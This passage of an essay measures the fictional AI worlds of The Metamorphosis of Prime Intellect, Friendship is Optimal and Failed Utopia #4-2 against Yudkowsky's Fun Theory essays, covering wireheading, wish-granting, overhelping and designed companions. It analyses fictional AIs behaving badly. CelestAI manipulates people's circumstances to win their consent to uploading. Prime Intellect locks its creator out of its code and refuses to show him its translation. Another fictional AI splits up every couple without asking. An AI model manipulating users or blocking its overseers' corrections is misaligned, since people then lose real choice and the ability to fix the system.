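|---|---|---|
| Our world | Yes | Yes |
| Path of courage | Yes, in proportion | No |
| Pearce's proposal | No | No |
| Cyberspace | For those who ask | For those who ask, with time limits since AnneMarie |
| Equestria | Minor pain only | Apparently not for former humans |

Caroline's sunburn in the seventh chapter is the closest thing in Williams's novel to the path of courage. She takes inventory of the derelict ship while the burn heals. It hurts, she learns from it to respect the sun, and it goes away.

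The pain in Death Contracts no longer has any practical use. When Yudkowsky defended the pain that stops people from putting a finger in the fire, one commenter answered, "Just regenerate the finger." Prime Intellect can do that. Death Jockeys want the pain partly for its intensity, it seems, and partly out of pride. Caroline is the thirty-seventh oldest human alive, which she regards as an accident and rather a bore, but she is proud of having once had rabies.

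The blurb for Williams's novel gives a sadder explanation, that she forgets her emptiness only in moments of violent exhibitionism. If so, she may value the pain mainly as a distraction. Her pride suggests that she also approves of it on reflection, and both could be true.

AnneMarie's case is much worse. According to a reader-written encyclopaedia on Fandom, Caroline invented the Death Contract and used one to take revenge on an enemy, AnneMarie. Both Pearce and Yudkowsky would want to eliminate pain that leaves someone permanently insane. Prime Intellect limits how long a contract can last, but not how severe the pain can be. Cyberspace therefore fails the criterion of proportionate pain, although only people who sign a contract risk such pain.

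Equestria is much closer to Pearce's proposal, at least for physical pain. Emotional pain still occurs, as Lars's first month shows, and CelestAI seems willing to allow it when it serves a purpose. TV Tropes also reports a remark by Iceman that CelestAI would satisfy even a serial killer's values, by designing ponies to be his victims. Some of them would enjoy it. If others didn't, Equestria could contain terrible suffering that no former human feels. That would be hard to reconcile with Iceman's other statement that CelestAI values the ponies it creates as much as humans, so this part of the grade is "not shown".

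### Wireheads

Yudkowsky also asks what a pleasure as strong as torture would be like. A torture victim will do anything to make the pain stop. Perhaps a person feeling the equivalent pleasure would want it to continue above everything else.

Some people in Cyberspace have found something like this by having Prime Intellect stimulate their pleasure centres, which nobody persuaded them to do. They are wireheads, people who get pleasure from direct action on the mind rather than from any activity or object.

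Their pleasure is intense but simple, so they fail the first test. *Sensual Experience* draws a related distinction between the strong signal sex organs send and the more complicated one taste buds send. But the test rules out only the crudest kind of wirehead. Prime Intellect could presumably add a beach, a warm breeze and a banquet, which would give the senses plenty to process without reducing the pleasure.

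The second test is more useful here. In his notes, Williams says the novel implies that the wireheads are not "existing" any more, even though they still use memory and processor time. This can't be literally true if they feel pleasure, because something has to exist to feel it. He probably means that the person is gone, so nobody remains who could want something else, regret the decision, or say whether this is a good life. Caroline's argument against the Change depends on a similar claim.

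Wireheads therefore can't approve of their lives afterwards. Some may have thought carefully beforehand, but Prime Intellect isn't allowed to interpret minds, so it would struggle to tell a considered decision from one made in a passing low mood. Time limits, like the ones it put on Death Contracts, would bring people back and let them choose again. They would need to wait a while before choosing, though, because someone who had just lost an overwhelming pleasure would probably beg for more, whatever she really thought of it.

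No pony in Iceman's story goes this far, and Lars still has company and something to do. But ponies can agree to changes in their minds, and even small changes carry a risk. A pony might give up a little boredom this century and a little curiosity the next, and be satisfied with each new state. After enough steps she could be a wirehead, which would have horrified the pony who agreed to the first one. Yudkowsky is wary of simplifying people's goals because he worries about how easily a mind could "collapse into a pleasure center". Preferring small changes to large ones protects her only if somebody also checks where they are leading.

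### The hedonist's reply

Several commenters on the essays didn't think wireheading was obviously bad. One remarked that people who tried it, even briefly, would never want it to stop. Another commenter objected that people with a slab of jelly in place of a brain wouldn't complain either, and that a wirehead's brain no longer works. Someone replied by asking what it doesn't work for, since it still has experiences. It may be useless for spreading genes, this person argued, but people should try to get past that aim anyway, and a separate program could look after self-preservation. Somebody else asked why it should be better to change what happens to people than to change how they feel about it. A commenter on *Sensual Experience* welcomed the idea that fun might not depend on complexity, because the same amount of fun would then take fewer bits to produce.

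The hedonists are right that a trait isn't valuable just because it evolved, and Yudkowsky can't condemn wireheads merely because their brains no longer solve problems. But evolution produced our pleasure centres too. A hedonist who dismisses the rest of what evolution gave us still has to explain why pleasure alone should determine what is valuable.

People also want many things that aren't feelings. A mother who hopes her sick daughter will recover would not accept a permanent false belief that the girl had recovered, however happy it made her. LessWrong's wiki entry *fun theory* lists pleasure as only one of the things people need, along with love, learning and challenge. A hedonist could correctly say that the mother would be perfectly content once she had the belief, but the people enjoying the fiery pit are content as well.

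None of this refutes someone who understands the alternatives and, after long reflection, still wants to be a wirehead, because reflection is Yudkowsky's own standard. But she has a reason to wait, since she can't change her mind once she is a wirehead. A committed hedonist would answer that she loses a year of bliss for each year she waits.

Pearce's proposal is harder to reject than wireheading. Creatures motivated by gradients of bliss would still prefer some things to others, so they could study, make friends, notice their mistakes, and tell us if they thought the change had been a bad idea. CelestAI might have offered Lars something similar, such as a better mood, without changing his opinion of ponies, so that he could judge Equestria for himself. But even in a better mood, he might have decided that he would rather be human, and CelestAI's instruction doesn't allow it to grant that.

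## Testing who steers, and why a good future is not a wish-granting machine

Both stories contain something close to a wish-granting machine, a system that gives people what they want without their having to understand it or work for it. The characters can have most of what they might ask for, but Lars can't have his human body back, and nobody in Cyberspace can choose to be mortal. Yudkowsky doesn't think even a perfect version of such a machine would be the best future available, though many people would. He gives his reasons in five essays about what people should do for themselves, which choices they should have, and how much a far stronger mind should do for them.

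### Buttons that do more and more

"Living By Your Own Strength" starts from our hunter-gatherer ancestors, who, as *31 Laws of Fun* summarizes it, strung their own bows, wove their own baskets, whittled their own flutes, did their own hunting and played their own music. Fictional utopias tend to offer people more and more buttons that they understand less and less. Yudkowsky would rather authors ask what the inhabitants could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they know how to build. He adds that life in a good future should make people stronger over time, so that they would seem more formidable than we are.

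Most of modern life fails this standard if it is applied strictly, since few people could build a refrigerator. It would also count against Caroline's boat. According to Williams, she makes it using saws with no visible power source and a small device that turns out to be an excellent welder, and she couldn't have built either. But she works out what kind of boat she needs, how to launch the parts, and how much food to carry. It seems fairer to ask whether she understands how her actions lead to their results, even if she can't explain every tool.

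Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* supports this looser reading. He uses "optimization" to mean steering the future toward outcomes that some agent ranks highly. A person lives by her own strength when she steers her own future and can understand, at least partly, how her actions lead to their consequences.

A wish removes most of that connection. Someone who asks Prime Intellect to put her on top of a mountain has some control over her life because she chose the outcome, but the machine does all the steering. She doesn't need to know anything about mountains, and she could make the same wish for six hundred years without getting any better at climbing them.

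### An easy way out that nobody takes

Yudkowsky argues in *Harmful Options* that gaining an option can hurt people even if they don't have to use it. This responds to a possible defense of wish-granting, that people who like climbing can still climb while everyone else wishes. An ideally rational agent shouldn't lose by gaining an option, because it can always carry on as before, but real minds have to spend effort considering their options. Yudkowsky remarks that anyone could write an unbeatable chess program in one line of code if the winning move were the only legal one.

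Some of Yudkowsky's evidence is about ordinary consumer choices. Someone who chooses one dessert from a menu of fourteen gives up thirteen others. He also recalls an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate it or were never offered one. This part of the essay is fairly weak, because Yudkowsky had not read the book he mentions on the subject, Barry Schwartz's *The Paradox of Choice*, and a commenter later linked to a report of research that found no significant effect.

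Yudkowsky's main argument doesn't depend on those studies. He imagines a computer game with a long, difficult route to each goal and a corridor, always visible at the edge of the screen, that bypasses all the enemies and leads to the same rewards. A player who never enters the corridor may still enjoy the game less, because she knows that every shot she fires is unnecessary. He also imagines a Devil who ruins a man's life by offering to grant wishes, without ever granting one.

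One commenter said that players of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* can bypass almost every obstacle through the ventilation system, which undermines the rest of the game even for those who don't use it. Another plays *Skyrim* on a high difficulty setting and is tempted to lower it after every hard fight, but still finds the game more satisfying on the higher setting. So the corridor makes a challenge worse without necessarily spoiling it.

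In Cyberspace, people can always ask Prime Intellect for a shortcut. This helps explain why Death Jockeys sign contracts instead of just resolving not to call for help. CelestAI can withhold shortcuts without a contract, because it is instructed to satisfy people's values and has no duty to obey their requests. If Light Sparks lost patience and asked for a spell he would rather have learned, CelestAI could refuse, while Prime Intellect would have to grant the request.

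"Devil's Offers" deals with temptations that are dangerous as well as easy, such as extremely addictive drugs. The objection in the eighteenth law is that people who live with such offers must go their whole lives without one moment of weakness, which is a very long time for immortals. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in Cyberspace has a one in ten thousand chance per year of asking Prime Intellect for permanent pleasure. About 6% would have done so by the time Caroline reaches Lawrence, 63% after ten thousand years, and nearly everybody after a hundred thousand.

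Caroline relies on this kind of reasoning when she tells Prime Intellect that everyone will eventually give in. But the reasoning only works if the yearly risk stays high enough. If people became better at resisting, so that the risk halved every century, only about 2% would ever give in. Neither Caroline nor Lawrence, who accepts her argument, considers this possibility. Cyberspace still does badly on the eighteenth law, because the offer never goes away.

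In his nineteenth law, Yudkowsky says that once people are strong enough to hurt themselves without outside help, stopping them may be too much interference. Whoever runs the world therefore shouldn't remove every danger, but should put dangerous options behind locks that are harder to open the greater the danger. By the time people can build a gun, for example, they should know what it does.

Cyberspace has a lock of roughly this kind, by accident. Prime Intellect is not allowed to work out which neurons do what, so people who want direct pleasure have to tell it which ones to stimulate. Lawrence's last order shows a simple way round this. He asks Prime Intellect to stimulate the neurons in his pleasure centre one at a time and remember the ones he likes. Anyone who thought of this order could give it, whether or not they understood what it would do to them.

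One commenter on *Harmful Options* asked who should be trusted to take people's choices away. Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replied that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. Parents are an exception, because they know much more than their children, care about them, and belong to a species with long experience of raising children. CelestAI easily meets the first condition, but humans have no experience of being raised by a superintelligence.

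### The two dangers of help

*Free to Optimize* is about what happens when the helper is much stronger than the person being helped. Yudkowsky describes help as another agent steering your future in roughly the direction you are already trying to steer it. A human helper can't do this very precisely, so you still have plenty to decide. Parents are cleverer than small children, but they can't predict the future or manage a child's life in fine detail.

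Even so, parents can help too much. Yudkowsky gives the example of children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. They still have things they could do, but they don't need to do any of them, and some never become strong. He thinks this depends partly on their genes, since some overhelped children do become strong.

He separates two dangers. Help can be so strong that your choices no longer affect what you get, or you can believe in the help so firmly that you no longer feel any pressure to use your own strength. Either can occur without the other. A person who knows nothing about her helper will keep trying, though her efforts may make no difference, while someone who wrongly expects a rescue may stop trying when her own efforts would have decided the outcome.

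Since the second danger depends on what people believe, the helper could lie, announcing that it won't step in and then doing so when things get bad. Yudkowsky jokes that this didn't go well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank, but that a superintelligence might be more convincing. He rejects the idea because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He is also reluctant to alter people so that they keep trying no matter how much help they expect, because he prefers to change environments before minds.

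### The million-dollar example

Yudkowsky explains the first danger with an example about money. A powerful AI studies your mind and circumstances and forecasts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. Its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250. You then earn the rest, as you would have anyway.

You could say that you earned 99.975% of the money and the AI helped with the rest. But if you had been the sort of person who would do nothing, the AI would have forecast that too and given you the full million. On this second view, you would have ended up with a million dollars whatever you did, so your work didn't steer anything.

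The essay defends the second view with Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave behind another box with a smaller sum. Yudkowsky would take just the closed box, treating his decision as something the predictor has already responded to. The AI's gift is likewise a response to how hard you were going to work.

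He then compares this with an AI that gives you a flat $1 million and leaves you to earn another $999,750 yourself. The table adds two more cases, because the size of a gift doesn't show how the AI would have behaved if you had been lazier.

| What the AI does | You work as usual | You do nothing | What your work adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives you $250 whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
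| Tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| Tops you up to $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $0 |

The flat million is four thousand times as large as the $250 top-up, but it constrains you less, because every dollar you earn adds to what you have. Under the top-up, each dollar you earn below the target reduces the gift by a dollar, like a welfare payment withdrawn at a rate of 100%. The flat gift doesn't address the second danger, though, because plenty of people would take the million and do nothing.

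The obvious objection is that a person who works can't tell the first two rows apart. In both, the AI hands over $250 and leaves, and she ends up with a million. If one case is worse for her, then the value of her life depends on how the AI reached its decision, which seems a strange thing to care about. Yudkowsky raises this objection and finds it a little scary, since it is hard to design an AI to help people who care about the details of its reasoning.

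He answers that people sometimes care how a result comes about. Nobody minds who cures cancer, but a million dollars is different if the whole point is to earn it yourself. If people don't want an outside agent to steer them too precisely, a helpful AI has to respect that preference, however awkward it is.

A commenter suggested ignoring the AI's reasoning and asking what it would have done if you had worked more or less hard, which seems to me a better answer. Another added that the difference in outcomes should be proportional to the difference in effort. The first two rows of the table then differ in an ordinary way, as two insurance policies can differ even if the holder never makes a claim.

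Another commenter thought that the second view exaggerates. Even under the top-up, the AI fixes a person's bank balance but lets her choose between a career with a small gift and a life of leisure with a fortune. The commenter is right, which limits what the example proves. The top-up makes her work pointless as a way of getting money, but she may have had other reasons to work.

### Prime Intellect waits, except about death

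CelestAI arranges lives in advance and Prime Intellect waits for requests, so one might expect CelestAI to fail mainly through the first danger and Prime Intellect mainly through the second.

In everyday matters, Prime Intellect avoids the first danger almost completely. The AI in the money example has to use its knowledge of your mind to predict what you will do, and Lawrence's rule against interpreting people's minds forbids Prime Intellect from doing that. Prime Intellect also has no target for how rich or accomplished you should be. People get what they ask for, so what they get depends heavily on what they choose.

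Preventing harm is different, because the First Law doesn't let Prime Intellect wait. On the first afternoon, it moves Mitchell, one of the two military men, to another building without asking. When Mitchell comes back and tries to shoot Lawrence, the gun vanishes, and Prime Intellect offers to return it if Mitchell promises not to use it. Mitchell's colleague Blake orders a nuclear strike and says nobody can revoke it, but Prime Intellect has already replaced every radioactive atom on the planet.

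Here Prime Intellect behaves like the AI that tops people up, except that it guarantees survival instead of money. It sets a minimum and supplies whatever is missing. It doesn't need a forecast, because it can act at the instant a bullet would have left the gun. Few readers will be sorry that Mitchell's and Blake's decisions had no effect. But Prime Intellect also takes away the effect of a lifeguard's or a surgeon's decisions, because nobody in Cyberspace will ever die for lack of their help.

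Lawrence's account of his neighbours gives some evidence of the second danger. He mentions people who eat or have sex all the time and rely on Prime Intellect to repair the results so that they can start again, though he doesn't say how many there are. The contracts are better evidence, because Death Jockeys who want to struggle have to arrange beforehand for help to be unavailable, which they wouldn't need to do if they could ignore it.

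Prime Intellect is also badly placed to notice the problem, because someone who does nothing but make requests fits its definition of a human. Lawrence explains that it has gradually come to think of a human as something that has desires, asks it to satisfy them, and then has more. Caroline objects that this is circular, since the Laws tell it to serve humans and it now defines humans as whatever it serves.

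So the guess about Prime Intellect is largely right, with the exception that it completely cuts the link between people's choices and their survival.

In his notes, Williams suggests that if Caroline and Lawrence wake up in Cyberspace after their life on the empty Earth, Prime Intellect will have learned not to rely entirely on what people think they need. It would then have told the lie that Yudkowsky considers, by making them believe that no help was coming. That would replace the second danger with the first, since Prime Intellect would be arranging their lives for their own good, much as CelestAI does.

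### CelestAI arranges the result

CelestAI has the two things that the AI in the money example needs: a target and a way to forecast what people will do, which in its case is reading their minds. An AI that wants you to have at least a million dollars has no reason to interfere if you are going to earn two million, but CelestAI wants to satisfy people's values, presumably as fully as possible, so it always has a reason to adjust something.

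Lars had some influence over when he asked CelestAI to change him, but very little over whether he would ask. One could say that he chose the change, but CelestAI had arranged his miserable month to bring him to that request. If he had been more stubborn, it would probably have tried a second month or something else.

CelestAI can't upload people without their consent, so that one decision is still theirs and still makes a difference. The last man on Earth never agrees, and CelestAI lets him die. But nearly everybody else gives in after CelestAI has influenced them or changed their circumstances. Consent protects people much better from a machine that would overrule them than from one that can choose what they will want.

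Parents, employers and advertisers also try to shape what people choose, and nobody thinks this makes every choice an illusion. Yudkowsky's point about human helpers explains why CelestAI's steering is different. An advertiser misjudges most of the people who see its advertisement, and different advertisers want different things, so people still have a lot of room to choose for themselves. CelestAI makes few mistakes and has no competitors left.

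A pony might never feel any of this. In the comments on *Free to Optimize*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether Yudkowsky really meant that a person could be in the same brain state in two situations but have more fun in one than in the other. Yudkowsky said he did, because "fun" in his sense is about what is worth having, and he gave the example of a man whose beloved may or may not be a real person. Ord replied that "fun" was then an odd name for it. People who think only experiences matter will find nothing wrong with Equestria on this point, even after considering the million-dollar example.

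Another commenter offered an evolutionary explanation for the wish not to be steered, arguing that nearly every creature that tried to manipulate our ancestors did so for its own benefit, and that people who didn't resist would have ended up as slaves. This inherited suspicion perhaps makes no sense when the helper is kind, but it seems appropriate toward CelestAI, which steers people toward friendship and ponies because its instruction requires them, whatever the person would have preferred.

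Equestria also has some of the second danger, since ponies know that CelestAI will look after them. CelestAI can counteract this for ponies who value effort, as it does by making Light Sparks learn his magic. Lars doesn't seem to value effort, so CelestAI has no reason to require it of him. The first danger is still more serious in Equestria, because it affects ponies whether or not they try hard. Whether CelestAI could honour a pony's wish not to be steered at all is a separate question.

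### Lawrence and his machine

"Amputation of Destiny" adds that people can lose something by living alongside much greater minds, even if those minds never interfere. Under the fourteenth law, gods stop a human from being the main character, which is a fault in fiction and probably in life. Yudkowsky advises writers to keep gods off the humans' playing field, and he thinks powerful AIs needn't be conscious or meddlesome.

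The physicists at ChipTec had studied the faster-than-light effect for years, but they lose their central role in under a minute, when Prime Intellect sees that the theory behind their work is wrong. No human physicist is likely to matter again. In Equestria, the superior mind rules as princess, which puts it about as far onto the playing field as it could be. CelestAI can make up for this by giving each pony a shard in which the story is about them. That would restore the feeling of being a main character, although CelestAI would have written the part.

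This affects even Lawrence, who built Prime Intellect. On the first day, he could change its rules by giving the Debugger a spoken command. While it was treating Caroline, it shut him out, and since then it has let him look at its mind but not change it. He has turned the night sky of his planet into a diagram of part of that mind, with the First Law as one pole star and the Second Law as the other, and has watched it for signs of trouble for nearly six hundred years.

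Lawrence isn't even allowed to see Prime Intellect's new code. During the Change, Prime Intellect translated its own program to run on new hardware, and he doesn't know whether it made a mistake. He worries especially about the error-handling parts, since they rarely run. Prime Intellect refuses to tell him anything about the translation. He once tricked it into displaying the ratio for showing him the new code, which was 1.065, just above the level at which it would have had to let him look.

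Caroline arrives believing that Lawrence has godlike control over his machine's direction. He does have privileges, and Prime Intellect's most senior copy reports directly to him. But the world would have been much the same even if he had spent six centuries becoming wiser. This is a severe form of the first danger, and it affects the problem he most wants to solve. In his notes, Williams says Lawrence's real failure was building a machine that prevents him from fixing what is wrong.

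The lock also has a benefit. Within hours of Prime Intellect's discovery, Mitchell was pointing a gun at Lawrence and demanding that he turn the machine off. If Lawrence could still edit the Laws, everyone alive would depend on his judgment, and on the judgment of anyone who could threaten or deceive him. He admits that he hadn't thought through what he was building. An ordinary resident may be better off now that Lawrence has lost that power. But nobody else gained it, so the mistakes he made in a hurry are permanent.

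There may also be many of them. Williams doesn't believe that even an entity of Prime Intellect's size could avoid all mistakes, because its knowledge and control would never be perfect, and he points out that the possible damage grows with its power. A wish-granting machine with a small fault could therefore be much worse than a clumsy one that people can repair.

### Better rules instead of wishes

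Yudkowsky's alternative came out of an idea about courts. As a boy at an Orthodox Jewish school, he had resented being told that medieval rabbis would always be wiser than modern ones, and he assumed that judges followed precedent for the same bad reason. Engineers, after all, don't treat their predecessors' decisions as binding. Then he learned the standard argument, which is that people can only make contracts and plans if they know how the courts will treat them. On this view, the law isn't there to make the world perfect. It gives people a predictable setting in which they can improve their own lives. (A commenter pointed out that the economist F. A. Hayek had said this long before.)

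In *Free to Optimize*, he extends the idea to superintelligence. If anything resembles a god, people will pray to it. Nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because people know that gravity doesn't adapt itself to individuals. They learn how it works and build better aeroplanes. He proposes that a superintelligence could give humanity a world with improved rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, and then stay out of the way. He says any alternative should be at least as good as this, but doesn't claim that this is the best possible help.

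The proposal addresses both dangers. A rule that treats everyone alike is like the flat million dollars, which stays the same however hard you work, so your efforts still make a difference. Waiting for a rescue is pointless because nobody is listening.

A version of Cyberspace built this way might have bodies that don't age and wounds that always heal, as a matter of physics. People would rely on this as we rely on gravity, but anyone who wanted to stand on a mountain would have to walk up it. Prime Intellect could hardly build such a world of its own accord, because the First Law forbids it to stand by while someone comes to harm and the Second forbids it to ignore a request. It came close to this kind of change when it removed all radioactive atoms from the whole planet at once. But it then kept every nuclear power station hot without working fuel and adjusted the buoyancy of ships one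 by one, so the rule had a long list of exceptions that no engineer could have worked out.

Lawrence's planet is a better model. Caroline can't call for help there, and the environment is strange but follows consistent rules. She estimates the length of her journey, about six thousand kilometres, by comparing how much of the ship and of a nearby mesa she can see from various distances. She notices that the sun no longer sets opposite the place where it rose, and picks a course that avoids it. After three weeks she finds a steady wind and uses it. Nobody adjusts any of this to suit her, and she gets across because she learns how it works. However, Lawrence is still the planet's god, and he intends to change the rules once she has beaten them.

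The last chapter of *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* goes too far. If Caroline and Lawrence really are alone, they live under stable rules and free of meddling gods, but Yudkowsky asked for improved rules, and these are the old ones, including hunger and old age.

Equestria would need bigger changes. Its separate shards would become one country, where a given spell was equally hard for everybody and CelestAI didn't decide who met whom. Online games already work more or less like this, and one commenter said the proposal reminded him of *Dungeons & Dragons* and *World of Warcraft*. The ponies would lose something, since Light Sparks might have no gift for magic and Lars's miserable month might last for years. A commenter who liked the idea of a challenging world still wanted to be able to leave it sometimes for an easier one, because people can despair. Fixed rules could include a place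 to rest, but they would provide no way to tell who needed it.

Most of the commenters' doubts were about whether the rules could be simple enough. One argued that the improvements we want concern complicated things like people and injuries, which have no simple description in terms of physics. "Wounds heal" sounds simple, but something has to decide whether a haircut counts as a wound. A rule that can do this may have to be intelligent. People would then be living under an alien mind that happened to be friendly, and they might find it easier to deal with something that at least seemed like a person.

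Yudkowsky apparently replied that rules can be complicated underneath and still be easy to use. A judge's reasoning is far more complex than the equations of electromagnetism, but people can predict judges better because judges think like them. The finished rules need to make sense to humans, and a mind that understood humans could aim for that. This seems a good answer for the usual cases, but it is less convincing for borderline ones, where people would still have to guess what the hidden intelligence would decide.

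Human law isn't an encouraging precedent. Yudkowsky says modern legal systems fail his test badly, because no single person can know all the regulations. When one commenter proposed a tax code about a page long, another asked whether earning one more dollar could add $2,000 to someone's tax bill. Others argued that laws can be unambiguous or easy to read but not both. A superintelligence would write better laws than a parliament does, but it might face the same trade-off.

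One commenter also objected to the spirit of the proposal, saying that he would lose all motivation to work if he knew someone had made the rules easier than those of ordinary life. It seems unlikely that most people would react this way, since farmers didn't give up when they got better soil. But he also wanted "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme" that an AI had thought up. Fixed rules don't provide those, because the people living under them can use them however they like but didn't choose them.

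Another commenter complained that courts which value consistency repeat their mistakes forever. Yudkowsky relies on what he calls a good initial choice of rules, and Lawrence's experience shows how much could go wrong with that choice. The Three Laws were stable, and everybody was equal under the first of them. Lawrence describes the system that connected them to Prime Intellect's other ideas as fairly simple, and says he hadn't had time to test it properly when the machine shut him out. The inhabitants of a world run by fixed rules would need a way to amend them. It would have to be slow enough that people could still make plans, and open to more than one person with a Debugger.

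## Testing whether companions are real and needed

People living under good rules could still be lonely. CelestAI and Prime Intellect can supply most of what people used to get from each other, so a reader has to check whether the inhabitants' companions are real and whether people still need each other.

### Partners made to order

Reedspacer, a user on an internet chat channel, said that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would probably be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky named this Reedspacer's Lower Bound. He says that if a proposed utopia would be less fun than the volcano lair, people should just have the lair, and he thinks this eliminates a surprising number of proposals.

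Yudkowsky's essay *Interpersonal Entanglement* argues against catgirls, his word for nonsentient romantic partners of either sex. (He says creating sentient partners raises a different class of objections.) He considers romance the most complicated thing people do. It involves another brain, and it mixes being kind to friends and family with negotiating with allies and outsmarting enemies. If people got the same pleasure from something simpler, they would lose the most complex kind of fun available to humans.

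One commenter replied that the catgirls Yudkowsky imagined were too undemanding. A chess computer isn't sentient, but the world's best player might find it a more interesting opponent than any human, and someone could design a nonsentient partner to be just as demanding. This seems right, so complexity can't be the whole reason for wanting a real partner, and some complexity, like that of a divorce, is unwelcome.

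*Sympathetic Minds*, which Yudkowsky published the day before, suggests a better reason. He distinguishes empathy from sympathy, though people usually exercise them together. Empathy is predicting another mind by putting your own brain into a similar state. Sympathy is feeling what the other person feels, so that you smile or wince when they do. He thinks sympathy may have started with a mother's love for her children and then spread to allies. He also thinks it depends on mirror neurons, which fire both when you do something and when you watch someone else do it. The distinction would still be useful if he were wrong about the neurons.

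A machine could predict people extremely well without any sympathy for them. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, but which still needs human help to make them. It would treat people as devices to operate. It might smile to get them to cooperate, but it wouldn't be happy for them. A nonsentient partner has the same defect, however interesting it is, because it can't return the gladness a person feels for it.

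People who can't find a partner might accept a nonsentient one. One commenter on *Interpersonal Entanglement* asked whether a nonsentient lover was worse than involuntary celibacy. Yudkowsky argues that the problem arises because evolution shaped men and women under conflicting reproductive pressures, so the partners each sex would most like to have don't match the ones who exist. Some individuals get lucky, but not everyone can. He would rather nudge the behaviour or desires of both sexes a little, and he bets that this could remove 90% of the needless frustration for a large part of the population. People would still have to love someone who wasn't designed to suit them.

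### *Failed Utopia #4-2*

Yudkowsky also wrote a short story, *Failed Utopia #4-2* (January 2009), about a machine that tries the other solution. A man named Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell with the most beautiful woman he has ever seen. A withered figure says that it is an AI. Its builder asked it to make people happy and gave it 107 precautions, including that it should never want to tamper with anyone's mind.

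The AI has concluded that men and women can make each other somewhat happy, but not as happy as they could be. It can't fix this without altering their minds, so it has separated them. The men are on Mars with newly created women called verthandi, and the women are somewhere far away with their own companions. Stephen's wife Helen and his daughter Lisa are healthy, but he won't see them for decades, and the AI tells him that Helen will not stay faithful that long. It expects humanity to be considerably happier starting in about a week. Then it dies, because one of the precautions makes it shut down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death.

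The verthandi aren't catgirls in Yudkowsky's sense. The woman in the cell is five minutes old, but she has feelings, is ashamed of what has happened to Stephen, and insists that she is a person. So the AI doesn't break the rule about real minds, but it does break the related rule in *31 Laws of Fun* against simplifying people's lives with artificially perfect partners. It also breaks the next rule, which is to nudge the mismatch between the sexes until people can solve it themselves, instead of solving it for them.

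The AI does strictly follow another law, which recommends changing the environment before changing minds. Yudkowsky's remedy might require small changes to people's desires, but the builder had ruled those out. Because the AI couldn't change minds, its only remaining option was to break up every couple on Earth. A precaution that sounds wise on its own can push a machine towards a much more drastic solution.

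Many readers liked the result. *My favorite depiction of utopia*, a later post on LessWrong, includes the story in a list of utopian or nearly utopian worlds, alongside *Friendship is Optimal*. Commenters pointed out that the people on Mars don't age, can't kill each other, and have plenty to eat, and that anyone who was single before has gained a great deal. Yudkowsky suspected some of them of disagreeing just to be contrary. But he admitted that he would probably press a button to swap our world for the story's, since people are dying now and the swap would give humanity more time to build a better AI.

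That answer compares the story's world with ours, so it doesn't show that the story's world is a good place to live. The story doesn't show that it is a bad one either. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky's typical-day rule should apply to bad news as well as good. Stephen spends the whole story in shock and ends it vomiting on the grass, but a typical day twenty years later might be very pleasant.

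The AI has certainly destroyed the relationships that people already had. Stephen wants Helen, and even the greatest happiness another woman could give him on Mars wouldn't give him what he wants. One commenter was most horrified that the men would no longer want to go back by the time they could build spaceships. Another asked what was so terrible about that if everybody was happier. Anyone who thinks a better marriage can replace an existing one without loss will side with the second commenter.

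The AI also thought of the opposite sex only as romantic partners. One woman commented that she would still miss her father, and a science fiction fan said that splitting fandom in two would badly damage a network of friends that made her happy. In *[SEQ RERUN] Failed Utopia #4-2*, a later discussion thread, a reader complained that Stephen mentions no female coworkers or board-game rivals, which makes women seem to exist only for romance and sex. Someone replied that the plot takes perhaps ten minutes and that Stephen is in extreme distress. This is a fair defence of Stephen but not of the AI, which had three hours to grow up and all of human culture to learn from.

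### Are the ponies people?

CelestAI also makes companions, and readers often ask whether Butterscotch is "real". They could be asking whether she has a mind of her own, or objecting that CelestAI made her to suit Light Sparks. The table separates these two concerns.

| | Nobody designed them for you | Somebody designed them for you |
|---|---|---|
| Not a person | An ordinary computer opponent | A catgirl |
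| A person | Helen; Dark Roast | A verthandi; Butterscotch, after Light Sparks uploads |

Dark Roast knew Light Sparks before either became a pony. Butterscotch probably changes rows during the story. While she is only a character in the game, CelestAI could be controlling her directly, and Light Sparks would then be feeling affection for something much like the paperclip maker's smile. Once CelestAI gives her a neural network of her own, she can presumably feel things whether or not he is watching.

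John David Pressman takes the strongest view of the ponies' status. His November 2025 essay "Varieties of Doom" separates several fears that people call AI doom. The first is that machines might satisfy every human desire, including the desire for company, better than other humans can, and leave people feeling useless. He reads Iceman's story as one solution, in which CelestAI generates a whole social circle for each person who uploads. In his reading, these companions are full people with about the same moral worth as the person they surround, but they exist only to be the ideal cast for that person's life.

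Pressman also explains why CelestAI would create ponies when it could keep everyone company by itself. People would resent spending every day with something so obviously better than they are, and a circle of ponies lets them forget that. He adds that everyone they meet is still CelestAI in disguise, which is hard to reconcile with the ponies being full people. An author controls her characters but doesn't have to consider their interests. If Butterscotch has experiences and wants things, she is somebody other than CelestAI, even though CelestAI made her and can predict everything she does.

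Hardly any of the ponies in Light Sparks's shard were ever human. If other shards are similar, the typical inhabitant of Equestria is a pony whom CelestAI created, like Butterscotch. If Pressman is right about the moral worth of these ponies, readers have paid too much attention to the former humans and too little to ponies like her. We learn much less about her days than about Light Sparks's. The thirteenth law is a warning against treating citizens as the gods' "sculpted material", a phrase that closely describes how Butterscotch came to exist.

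Yudkowsky had warned against creating people carelessly in two essays from December 2008. "Nonperson Predicates" deals with the risk of doing it by accident. An AI that predicts someone by simulating her in enough detail may have created another person, and deleting the simulation would kill that person. He therefore wants a test that can establish with certainty that a program is not a person. The test may mistakenly flag a program that isn't one, because that error is only inconvenient. "Can't Unbirth a Child" is about creating a new mind on purpose. Once the mind exists, its maker has obligations to it and can't undo the decision. Yudkowsky would prefer that the first superintelligence not be a person.

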